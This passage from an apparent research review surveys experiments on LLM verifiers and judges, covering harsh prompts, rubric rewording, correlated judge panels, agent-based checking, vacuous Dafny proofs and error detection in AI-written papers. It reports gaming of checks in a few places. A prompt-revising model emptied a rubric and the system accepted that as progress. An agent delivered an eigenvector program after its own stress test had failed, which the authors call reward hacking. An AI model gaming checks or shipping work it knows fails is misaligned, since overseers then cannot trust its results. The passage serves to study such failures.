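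*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) uses a lower threshold. A prompt for GPT-5.4 tells the model to treat a proof as correct if it would earn 5 or more out of 7, so a proof with 5 marks counts as correct in this study but not in the other. Human marking is also too inexact for a threshold between 6 and 7, since the two experts who marked proofs for Ospanov and colleagues often gave the same proof different marks.

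Naik and colleagues rescored IMO-GradingBench with the looser cut-off, which also accepts 6 marks. Balanced accuracy and self-consistency shifted for most models, but the mixed set of prompts still helped. A lower cut-off should make lenient models look better and strict prompts look worse.

### When strict instructions help

Strict instructions can improve a verifier's scores if it would otherwise be too generous. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had LLMs mark two university computer science exams that pairs of human graders had already marked. They compared a neutral prompt with one that told the model to be harsh, award the lowest defensible score, and never give partial credit for code that does not run.

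On the first exam, which had 570 students, the two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. Under the harsh prompt, 14 of 17 open models missed the graders' average by 8 marks or more, and three gave almost every student zero. The instructions about credit, not the tone, caused these errors. When the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept those instructions, one of the three models still gave almost everyone zero. The harsh prompt affected the leading closed models in the same way but much less. For example, GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks.

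On the second exam, with 1,038 students, the same harsh prompt made seven of the 17 open models more accurate. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 had given marks that were too high, and the harsh prompt lowered their marks towards the human average. The higher a model's marks had been, the more the harsh prompt tended to improve its accuracy. A developer who tested only this exam might have concluded that harsh prompts improve grading in general.

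The explanations given with the scores suggest that some of the models could still tell good work from bad. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero had explanations listing partial credit, but the models followed the instruction to withhold it.

### Six versions of one rubric

Naik and colleagues let an agent revise many prompts and combine the resulting verdicts. Repeatedly rewriting a single prompt is more common, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems that improve their own prompts, using an LLM's scores to decide which changes to keep. In one, a verifier rated the quality of 54 software directories from 1 to 5. After each round, Wahi analysed where its ratings differed from the reference labels and revised the verifier's prompt. The counts below are calculated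 from the paper's percentages.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Ratings that matched the label, out of 54 | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Cap on the score for one kind of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for reasoning through the check | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Cap on the score for a second kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
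| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the prompt's content produced no gain. The last round kept the same rubric but required the verifier to write its rationale before its score, which raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. A plausible explanation is that an LLM writes its reply from start to finish, so a rationale written after the score can only justify it.

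The gain is small, at five more directories than in round 5 and three more than with the original rubric, each measured in a single run. The labels are also weak, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. The final prompt matched 80% of the human labels on a 15-directory subset used for tuning, but only 51.9% of all labels on the full set. Wahi attributes the difference to overfitting, but the model-written labels could also be responsible, and the design cannot separate the two.

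Telling a verifier to look harder may not help if it examines the right lines but misjudges them, as in one of Wahi's examples. A code library contained passwords and discarded all its error messages, yet the verifier rated it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive.

In an earlier version of the system, the model that revised the prompts replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, so the verifier's replies no longer contained ratings. The scoring program then filled in a 3 for every rating. Because 3 was closer to the typical human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric as an improvement.

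### Wording that should make no difference

To decide whether one prompt is better than another, researchers need to know how much verdicts vary between prompts that mean the same thing. *JudgeSense* measures this with 880 items and 25 models. Each model judges each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. In one pair, the first prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second asks whether it is "accurate". The effect of rewording is the agreement between calls with the same wording minus the agreement between calls with different wordings, so it doesn't include the model's ordinary inconsistency.

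| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which lets a verdict move by one step. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. They had set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After accounting for similarities between models from the same company, they could establish a loss above 2 points only for coherence and factual accuracy.

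A verifier that often disagrees with itself can look insensitive to wording, because its agreement is already low before the wording changes. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence through an agent program instead of directly, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4. *JudgeSense* therefore excludes from its averages any result with self-agreement below 90%.

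The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired wordings were equivalent. In a much smaller test of two OpenAI models on ten questions, Yagubyan found that switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases.

Neither study measures how much accuracy a better wording could add. *JudgeSense* gives a perfect score to a verifier that makes the same mistakes under both wordings. The difference in accuracy between two wordings cannot exceed the share of verdicts that change between them, and it is usually smaller because some changes correct mistakes while others introduce them. But changes of a few points are common enough that a small gain from one new prompt, such as Wahi's gain of three directories over the original rubric, needs to be tested again with other wordings.

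### Formats and default scores

The benefit of a prompt can also depend on which model is checking and whose work it checks. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on plans for using software tools, including which functions to call and in what order. The verifier scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects, and the researchers compared these scores with those from a program that had the correct plan.

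One test replaced a free-form prompt with a structured one that had a separate rubric for each aspect. When Qwen3-32B checked plans by Llama 3.3 70B, the structured prompt raised agreement with the program by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B checked plans by the much smaller SmolLM3-3B, agreement rose by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but fell by 0.8 points on hard ones. Two pairings are too few to show what caused the difference.

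Turning QwQ-32B's extended reasoning on or off changed agreement by at most 0.3 points. This is in some tension with Wahi's result, where writing the rationale first was the only change that helped. The tasks and interventions differ, though, so neither result establishes when reasoning helps a verifier.

When six verifiers of very different sizes checked plans for hard requests without seeing the correct plan, they reached nearly the same agreement. For plans by Qwen3-32B, all six fell between 81.1% and 81.7%. Verma and colleagues call this a structural ceiling, caused mainly by the difficulty of the task. But their prompt had made full marks the default score. When they changed the default to 0.5, average agreement rose by 1 point or less for the three strongest generators, and by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. A generous default lowers agreement most where many plans are wrong,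 so for weak generators it caused part of the ceiling.

Another part comes from the scoring, because the program can give fractions that the verifier cannot. If a plan includes three of the four tools it needs and no others, the program gives it 0.75 for tool selection. The closest scores available to the verifier are 0.5 and 1, so agreement can be at most 75%. Hard requests probably produce more of these partly correct plans, and no prompt could remove the loss while keeping the same three scores.

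### Reversing the rubric

Attempts to improve a rubric assume that the verifier uses it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of the criterion while keeping the conversation and the answer the same. The test used 1,000 medical conversations, with answers from the models Gemma and Llama. An answer that satisfies a criterion should fail the opposite one, so the verdict should change every time. It changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

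Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were rejections. The verifier ruled that 82.4% of Gemma's answers violated both the original criterion and its reversal. Some of these double rejections may be legitimate. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and its reversal, "gives a wrong dose". The researchers reviewed the reversed criteria by hand, but a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them.

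A companion test kept the criterion the same and varied the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The verifier accepted the first and rejected the second in 37.7% of 493 pairs, whereas random verdicts would do so in 25%. It rejected the first and accepted the second in 17.8% of pairs.

Both tests used Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier, a small model that was already old when the study appeared. The results don't show how current models behave, but they are a reason to repeat the test on them. The test is easy to run, and it is useful because a better criterion cannot help a verifier that ignores it.

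### Strictness, access and discrimination

Some measures of agreement are unaffected by how strictly a model marks. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used Kendall's τ, which compares how people and a model rank pairs of items. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If a model takes one mark off every essay, its ranking doesn't change, so τ stays the same.

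One study tested edited rubrics on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, two older models. The edits added background and three marked examples, and the models were asked about each criterion in a separate call. Compared with asking about all the criteria at once, these changes raised GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on every aspect of the essays, but the gains varied widely. For word choice on one essay task, τ, the measure of agreement, rose from 0.439 to 0.554, while for content on another it rose only from 0.696 to 0.698. For Llama, much of the benefit came from the separate calls, and the added examples and background sometimes reduced agreement.

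Breaking a judgement into parts did not always help. On a test of how well answers followed instructions, GPT-4o reached a τ of 0.536 when it gave one overall rating. When it answered a list of yes-or-no questions in a single call, τ was 0.167, and its answers were heavily skewed towards yes. Asking the questions in separate calls raised τ to 0.464, still below the τ for the overall rating.

These gains in ranking, together with the fall in both error rates that Naik and colleagues measured, are the best evidence that prompts can improve discrimination and not just change strictness. A prompt can do this by drawing on an ability the model already has. GPT-OSS-120B could already find most of the errors in the proofs, and varied prompts helped the verifier use that ability. A prompt can also supply something the model lacked, such as a counterexample to a false lemma or examples of how human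 graders apply a scale. By contrast, the GIMO prompt, the harsh exam instructions and the changed default score mainly changed the threshold for acceptance. That can be worth doing when a verifier is too lenient for its use, but the developer still has to choose between more false acceptances and more false rejections.

None of these experiments establishes an error floor. Wahi made no progress in four rounds of revising one rubric in one way, but a different kind of change then helped. GPT-OSS-120B still accepted 14% of flawed proofs after a search of about 30 rounds, and some of those proofs may have lost only a single mark. Naik and colleagues leave open whether fixing the remaining errors of even the strongest models would require more mathematical ability or only better prompting.

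## Experiments that change the checking procedure

A developer can also change how a verifier reaches its verdict. The easiest way is to collect more judgements of the same evidence, from one model or from several. Other procedures let the verifier run programs and open files, which can give it new evidence, or leave the decision to a proof checker.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) gave 1,000 questions to nine LLMs from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each question has two sentences, and each LLM decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label is the answer that most of 100 human annotators chose.

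Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391. (This is the correlation between the errors themselves, so it isn't comparable with the hidden-score correlation ρ in the copula model.) A formula from survey statistics converts φ into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes, of which the first five judges provide 1.96. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so an unlimited panel with this correlation would equal about 2.6 votes.

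All nine judges were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of questions that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. On 29 of the 51, the judges all gave the same wrong answer, so 9.1% of the panel's 319 unanimous answers were wrong. For independent judges of the same accuracy, the figure would be about 0.02%.

Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentence questions and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses.

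| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the 1,000 questions above) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (which of two explanations fits) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member once, by 0.2 points. This comparison slightly understates the panel's value, because nobody can identify the best judge without reference labels. The worst judge scored 64.4% on the first test, so a majority vote protects a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust.

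Some of the shared errors could come from ambiguous questions, since Kohli deliberately included many on which the annotators disagreed. Wrong reference labels would also appear as shared errors. To test the first explanation, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement. This reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.06, so shared difficulty of that kind explains little of the correlation. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

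Part of the rest may be explained by the judges using the word "contradiction" more broadly than the annotators did. It accounted for 51% of the judges' mistaken answers on the questions they all missed, although it was the right answer to only 16.5% of questions in the whole set. If the judges did use the word more broadly, the instruction is partly at fault because it never defined it.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering reduced the panel to 1.94 votes and lowered its accuracy to 69.2%. Using models from different companies didn't help much either. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and a panel of the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes. Excluding one unstable method, more elaborate voting rules closed at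 most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. In six of nine cases, removing a judge made the panel more accurate.

### More information from each score

An ordinary LLM judge also discards some of what the model computes. Before writing a score, the model assigns a probability to every possible score, but the judge reports only the score it writes. Two attempts at a task can therefore both get 5 out of 5 even if the model gave that score a much higher probability for the first attempt.

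Kwok and colleagues' system, LLM-as-a-Verifier, averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it. If the model gives 5 a probability of 70% and 4 a probability of 30%, the result is 4.7. The system also uses a 20-level scale, repeats each evaluation and scores three criteria separately: whether the work meets every requirement, whether the output is as expected, and whether the logs are free of errors.

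One example is a task to speed up a database query without changing its results. Only the successful attempt compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the verifier, scored both attempts 100 times. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, it scored the successful attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times, so breaking ties at random would have made it right about 56 times. Averaging over the same five scores made it right 69 times, and averaging over 20 levels made it right 77 times. However, averaging also ranked the failed attempt higher 31 times with five levels and 23 times with 20, which never happened with whole-number scores.

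Kwok and colleagues then used 200 recorded attempts at command-line tasks to measure how often the verifier scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probabilities of 20 score levels instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Average 16 evaluations instead of using 1 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Combine three criteria instead of using the best one | 76.4% | 78.3% |

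The gains overlap, and even in the best of these results, more than a fifth of the comparisons are wrong. Repeating the evaluation brings smaller and smaller gains, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to biases that the evaluations share on harder examples. The models of correlated checks predict this pattern.

In use, the system chooses one of several attempts at a task. It raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 83.1% to 86.5% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A perfect choice among the same attempts would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier captured 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, it raised the rate from 76.1% to 78.2% out of a possible 84.4%, or 25% of the gain. It helped most on pairs of robot videos, where the verifier judged which robot had made more progress and scored 87.4%, against 70.8% for the same model giving ordinary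 scores.

In all these tests, the system compares attempts and picks a winner, even when every attempt has failed. The tests therefore don't measure wrongful acceptance.

### Checking the finished work

LLM-as-a-Verifier reads only the agent's record of its work. Agent-as-a-Verifier, built by Sun, Chen and colleagues, also inspects the files the agent left behind and runs tests on them.

One LLM first turns the agent's record into a list of specific claims and notes which claims depend on which. A second LLM, which sees only the task and some information about the starting files, writes the requirements for the finished task. This keeps the agent's account from narrowing what gets checked. A critic then looks for a case that would satisfy the requirements but fail the task, or the reverse, and sends faulty requirements back for repair.

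For each requirement, one LLM proposes a test, a second runs it and a third reviews the result. An ordinary program combines the reviewed results into a verdict, so no LLM can award a pass directly. Only a conclusive test can show that a requirement is unmet. The system reports "unverified" if a necessary check crashes or if only the agent's record supports the final result.

The main experiment used the 89 command-line tasks described earlier. Each task had five attempts, and the choice between them matters on only 36 tasks, because on the others all five succeeded or all five failed. With the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of the 36 tasks and LLM-as-a-Verifier did so on 24.

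The comparison favours Agent-as-a-Verifier in two ways. First, Luna's score probabilities aren't available, so LLM-as-a-Verifier had to use written scores and lost its main advantage. LLM-as-a-Verifier's published result with DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose score probabilities are available, corresponds to about 28 of 36. Second, the scoring counts a task as a success if any of the attempts tied for first place succeeded, and a system with five possible verdicts can produce many ties. Agent-as-a-Verifier is also slower, taking tens of minutes per attempt, while LLM-as-a-Verifier takes seconds per comparison.

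The six tasks that Agent-as-a-Verifier missed fall into three equal groups.

| Tasks | What happened | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system checked a failed attempt against files that the agent itself had produced | Wrongful acceptance |
| 2 | The system read one clause of the task too literally and refuted the only successful attempt | Wrongful rejection |
| 2 | The system could not run the decisive test, so it verified none of the attempts | Missing evidence |

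In one task from the last group, the test required an image-segmentation model that would not run in the verifier's restricted environment. A better-equipped environment might have helped, but a more capable verifier would not have.

### Errors that a stronger model fixed

Sun, Chen and colleagues also replaced Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra in every role and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They reran only selected tasks on which they had already found errors by hand.

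In one task, an agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and save the one ranked fifth. On a failed attempt, Luna accepted the agent's ranking as proof that the saved document was the right one. Terra required only what it could observe, namely that the agent's record listed this document fifth and that the file contained it. One check was unavailable, so Terra returned a partial verdict instead of wrongly accepting the attempt.

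Luna rejected a successful attempt at the same task because no tool output showed the version number of a required software package. Terra's reviewer objected that a missing printout doesn't prove the version was wrong, and the revised check found other evidence that it was right. With both corrections, the system chose the successful attempt.

Both models still made two other errors. They accepted a failed database recovery because they checked the recovered data against the database that the agent had repaired. They also rejected a successful video-processing program for using `sys`, a standard part of Python, because the task mentioned only three other packages.

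Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that a stronger model fixes errors in finding and using evidence, but not errors in deciding what counts as proof or what the task means. Their examples fit this conclusion, but are few and hand-picked. The researchers didn't count how many errors Terra fixed, and they reran only tasks with known errors, so they can't tell whether it would make new ones on other tasks. A still better model might fix the remaining errors, as might a rule against using the agent's own output as the reference.

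### Returning the failed checks to the agent

The same system can report failed checks to an agent while the agent is still working. With this feedback, an agent solved 11 of 12 research-level mathematics problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. In one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The verifier showed by analysis that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it. The feedback made runs about ten times longer, so the gains include the benefit of extra working time.

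### A solution that passed the benchmark

Agent-as-a-Verifier also rejected a program that the benchmark had given full marks. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue λ of a small matrix A and the corresponding eigenvector v. These must satisfy Av = λv within a small tolerance for rounding.

For a two-by-two matrix with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the program used v = (b, λ − a) whenever b wasn't zero. The formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer keeps only about 16 digits. The verifier tested 4,083 matrices and found one in which a was about −5.4 × 10²³. At that size, λ and a rounded to the same number, so the program computed λ − a as zero and its answer didn't satisfy the equation. The equivalent formula v = (λ − d, c) passed on the same matrix, so the task's requirement could be met.

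The benchmark missed the fault because its two correctness tests used the same random matrix for each size. Its speed test used 100 more matrices per size but never checked the answers.

Sun, Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. That seems too strong, because the input is extreme and the program works on ordinary matrices. But the agent delivered the program even though one of its own stress tests had reported a failure on a two-by-two matrix. The task made no exception for large numbers, so the verifier was right to reject the program. A study that treats the benchmark's label as correct would still count this as a wrongful rejection.

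### New evidence or more effort?

Agent-as-a-Verifier does much more work than the method it beat, so its advantage might come from the extra work rather than the evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these two explanations. Its verifier checks agents that operate a phone or computer through the screen. It can look at the screen and also read the files and databases that the agent's actions changed.

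On a set of Android phone tasks, the verifier decided more cases and was right more often when it had access to stored data. Without access, it reached a decision in 45% of cases and was right in 77.0% overall, counting every abstention as a rejection. With access, it decided 82% of cases and was right in 90.5%. It wrongly accepted three results either way. Every additional correct decision drew on a file or an app's stored records, which shows that the improvement came from the data itself. For instance, a screen may show an edited note, but only the file shows whether the app saved it.

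On a set of Android cases that included many on which earlier checks had disagreed or abstained, repeating the same check helped less than adding a run that could also examine images. The best single run agreed with the benchmark 79.1% of the time, and combining three runs raised agreement to 80.9%. Adding the image-reading run raised it to 87.0%. An image-reading run still helped when the total number of runs was the same.

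When the verifier has only a recording, the advantage is much less clear. On 284 difficult recordings, a simple judge scored 57.4% with one call and 58.5% with ten, while *VeriCUA* scored 68.7% on a restricted budget and 70.4% without the restriction. Plain accuracy overstates this gap. In balanced accuracy, the unrestricted version scored 68.3% and the single call 64.8%.

A differently designed single-call judge did better still, with a balanced accuracy of 88.2% against 86.3% for *VeriCUA* when both used the same model on the full set of 1,019 recordings. With Claude Opus 4.8, it reached 69.7% on the difficult recordings, also slightly ahead. *VeriCUA* used at least 345,000 tokens (units of text) per recording, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. This fits Aksu's result that extra checks cannot recover information missing from the evidence, though a more thorough reading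 can still find details that a quick one misses.

### Finding the relevant screenshots

Sometimes the evidence is in the recording but the verifier doesn't find it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft built to check agents that carry out tasks on websites. It writes its criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's work can't influence them. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. If a screenshot conflicts with the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.

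The developers compared the Universal Verifier with two older verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, and also ran the older two on its model. The results below are for 106 runs labelled by outside annotators. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published error rates.

| Verifier | Model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 64% |
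| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 77% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 74% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 72.5% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 80.5% |

With the newer model, both older verifiers accepted fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones. WebVoyager's balanced accuracy rose by 13 points, while WebJudge's fell by 1.5, so the new model mostly made WebJudge stricter.

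Rosset and colleagues argue that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, not its model. On these runs, it leads WebVoyager with the same model by only 3.5 points. The published rates imply that about 17 of the runs succeeded, so changing the verdict on one successful run moves a rejection rate by about 6 points. On the company's own set of 140 runs, the lead is larger, 83.5% to 73%, and the Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of failed runs. But the developers used that set to choose between versions of the Universal Verifier, which probably inflates its results there.

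The high rejection rate may partly reflect mistakes by the annotators. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed real faults or deferred to a confidently worded explanation.

When the developers let a coding agent revise their best version, on condition that wrongful acceptances did not rise, the verifier's agreement with the human labels improved again. The same agent reached only about 70% of the experts' level of agreement when it started without their prompts.

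### Exact checkers and empty specifications

For some tasks, a program can decide exactly whether an output meets a rule. Such a checker is called sound if it never accepts an output that breaks the rule.

In an early experiment, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning problems. GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers and much better when an exact program checked them. Just asking it for another answer after each rejection preserved most of the gain.

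These problems have rules that are easy to state in full. For most software, someone must first write a specification, a formal description of what the program should do. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an LLM writes both the specification and the program. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A Dafny program can include postconditions, statements about the result that the checker must prove for every permitted input.

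If the only postcondition for a program that should return the largest number in a list is that the result isn't negative, a program that always returns 0 passes. The proof is valid even though the program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. If there is no postcondition, Dafny proves only general properties, such as that the program will finish.

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method for generating Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on three sets of programming exercises. The second and third rows of the table give the share of programs the proof checker accepted.

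| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts accepted by the proof checker | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Attempts that passed the exercise's tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

On LiveCodeBench, the proof checker accepted 9,731 programs, but only 5,819 passed the tests (last row). So at least 40% of the accepted programs did not pass, including 283 that never reached the tests. The proof checker made no mistake, because in most cases its task did not include proving that the program gave the right answer.

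The 1.9% figure is an imperfect measure of meaningful postconditions, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification and can be trivial even if it refers to one. The second row is easier to interpret, since about nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition at all, probably because the method's example prompt had none either. The prompt listed expected results, but Dafny assumes these during the proof and tests them only when the program runs. The figures apply only to this method and do not estimate how often verified code in general lacks a meaningful postcondition.

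### Specifications that say the wrong thing

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every verified component to have a postcondition that refers to the specification. It fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 attempts on one set of exercises and 1,545 of 6,870 on a harder set. Of the verified programs, 11.5% in the first set and 14.8% in the harder set still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to another programming language.

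A further check on the harder set tests the specifications more directly. It turns each postcondition into a program, tests whether that program accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones, and examines the conditions that the specification places on inputs. Of 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 passed this fuller set of checks. Many of the other 781 may work correctly, but their proofs don't establish that they do what the exercise required.

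Formal mathematics has the same problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a case in which an LLM translated a published statement about special functions into a formal language. A check that translated the formal version back judged it faithful, but a later review found that two of the formal version's assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem had a valid proof but established nothing.

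The project then added an automatic test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and contradictory assumptions are the likely reason. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) describes a similar screen for proofs about software. The screen confirms that the specification hasn't changed and searches for five patterns that make a proof empty, such as an update operation that discards the new data and returns the starting state. The search misses any pattern that its designers didn't include.

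Checks can also leave out part of the question. Yin points out that substituting a proposed solution into an equation confirms that it works but can't show that no other solution exists. A verifier that only substitutes will accept x = 2 as a complete answer to x² = 4 and miss x = −2. Repeating the substitution, or doing it more precisely, would never reveal the omission. The verifier would need to require that the answer list every solution, and use a method that can prove none is missing.

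## Experiments that change the verifier model

The strongest evidence that verifiers make fewer errors as models improve comes from economics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of the errors in AI-written public policy papers LLMs find. In early 2025, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, found about 30%. By February 2026, the best models found five in six. In July, a model called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

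### One known error per paper

The two economists run a project at the University of Zurich in which AI wrote 1,000 policy evaluations between January and April 2026. Each evaluation estimates the effect of a policy such as a tax, subsidy or law. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so the economists needed automatic verifiers and a way to tell which to trust.

The first step was a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which defines the types of error to look for. Suppose a paper reports that a policy had an effect of 15 percentage points, based on data from the US Census Bureau. There is a definite answer to whether the data came from the Bureau and whether the analysis gave 15, so a good verifier should report either claim if it is false.

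In the main test, each paper has one known error, and the score is recall, the share of these errors that the verifier detects. The best verifier missed about 70 of every 100 errors in early 2025, 17 in February 2026 and 1 in July. A missed error is close to a wrongful acceptance, although a verifier can miss the known error and still object to the paper for another reason.

The lowest price at which a verifier could find half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year. Combinations of mostly open models were especially good value.

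If this task has an error floor, it is probably no higher than about 1%. But the result covers only one of the two kinds of mistake, and only errors that the codebook defines. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that CRED includes every error a verifier could check for.

### What the 99% leaves out

A verifier can raise its recall by reporting more doubtful problems, just as a harsh prompt can reduce wrongful acceptances by rejecting more of everything. Measuring precision, the share of reported problems that are real, guards against this. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured it with an expert's help, but only for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The 99% therefore has no matching measure of precision.

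Recall also falls when a paper contains more than one error, and most papers probably do. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* that an AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 of the Zurich papers and severe ones in 842. These counts may include false alarms. In a separate exercise, several AI models and a human reviewer examined 100 papers accepted by the five leading economics journals and flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. Most were minor, but one paper in ten had at least one grave error.

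Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found the verifiers' confidence scores too unreliable for a journal to use safely in deciding which papers need no human check. If the scores were well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence would be right, and a person could skip the papers on which the verifier was nearly certain.

### Planted errors and natural errors

Other tests give lower figures. *FLAWS* (2025) inserted errors into scientific papers and asked five models to identify the faulty text. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors, even though each model could name ten passages per paper.

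A year later, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reported results for 357 errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, graded from subtle to blatant. The three strongest systems, two of them built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two open models caught less than 3% of all errors, even in machine-learning papers, which they had been tuned to review.

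These results are all compatible with the 99%, because the papers, errors and models all differ. But they show that a recall figure applies only to the set of errors it was measured on. Whoever plants the errors decides how subtle they are, and could produce almost any score by changing the mix of subtle and obvious ones.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which every system missed the same seven of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The systems might share a blind spot, but nobody checked all 100 errors by hand in a close reading of the papers, so some of the seven may be faulty test items. It is also unknown whether planted errors resemble those that researchers make by accident, or how common each type is in real papers.

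Evidence on natural errors is scarcer and less encouraging. For *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), the economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several models published theory papers with known flaws, including Jean Tirole's well-known 1985 paper on asset bubbles. Every model at first endorsed Tirole's proof. Once Toda pointed to a suspect step, the models helped him check it with less effort, but they did not find the flaw without substantial human guidance. Some corrections had circulated long enough to appear in the models' training data, which should have made the task easier.

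Toda's experiments date from June 2026, a month before the 99% result, so newer models may do better. The tasks are also quite different. Researchers can use a codebook of known error types to decide what to test for, but an unexpected flaw in a proof may not fit any of those types.

### Fifteen models checking one another

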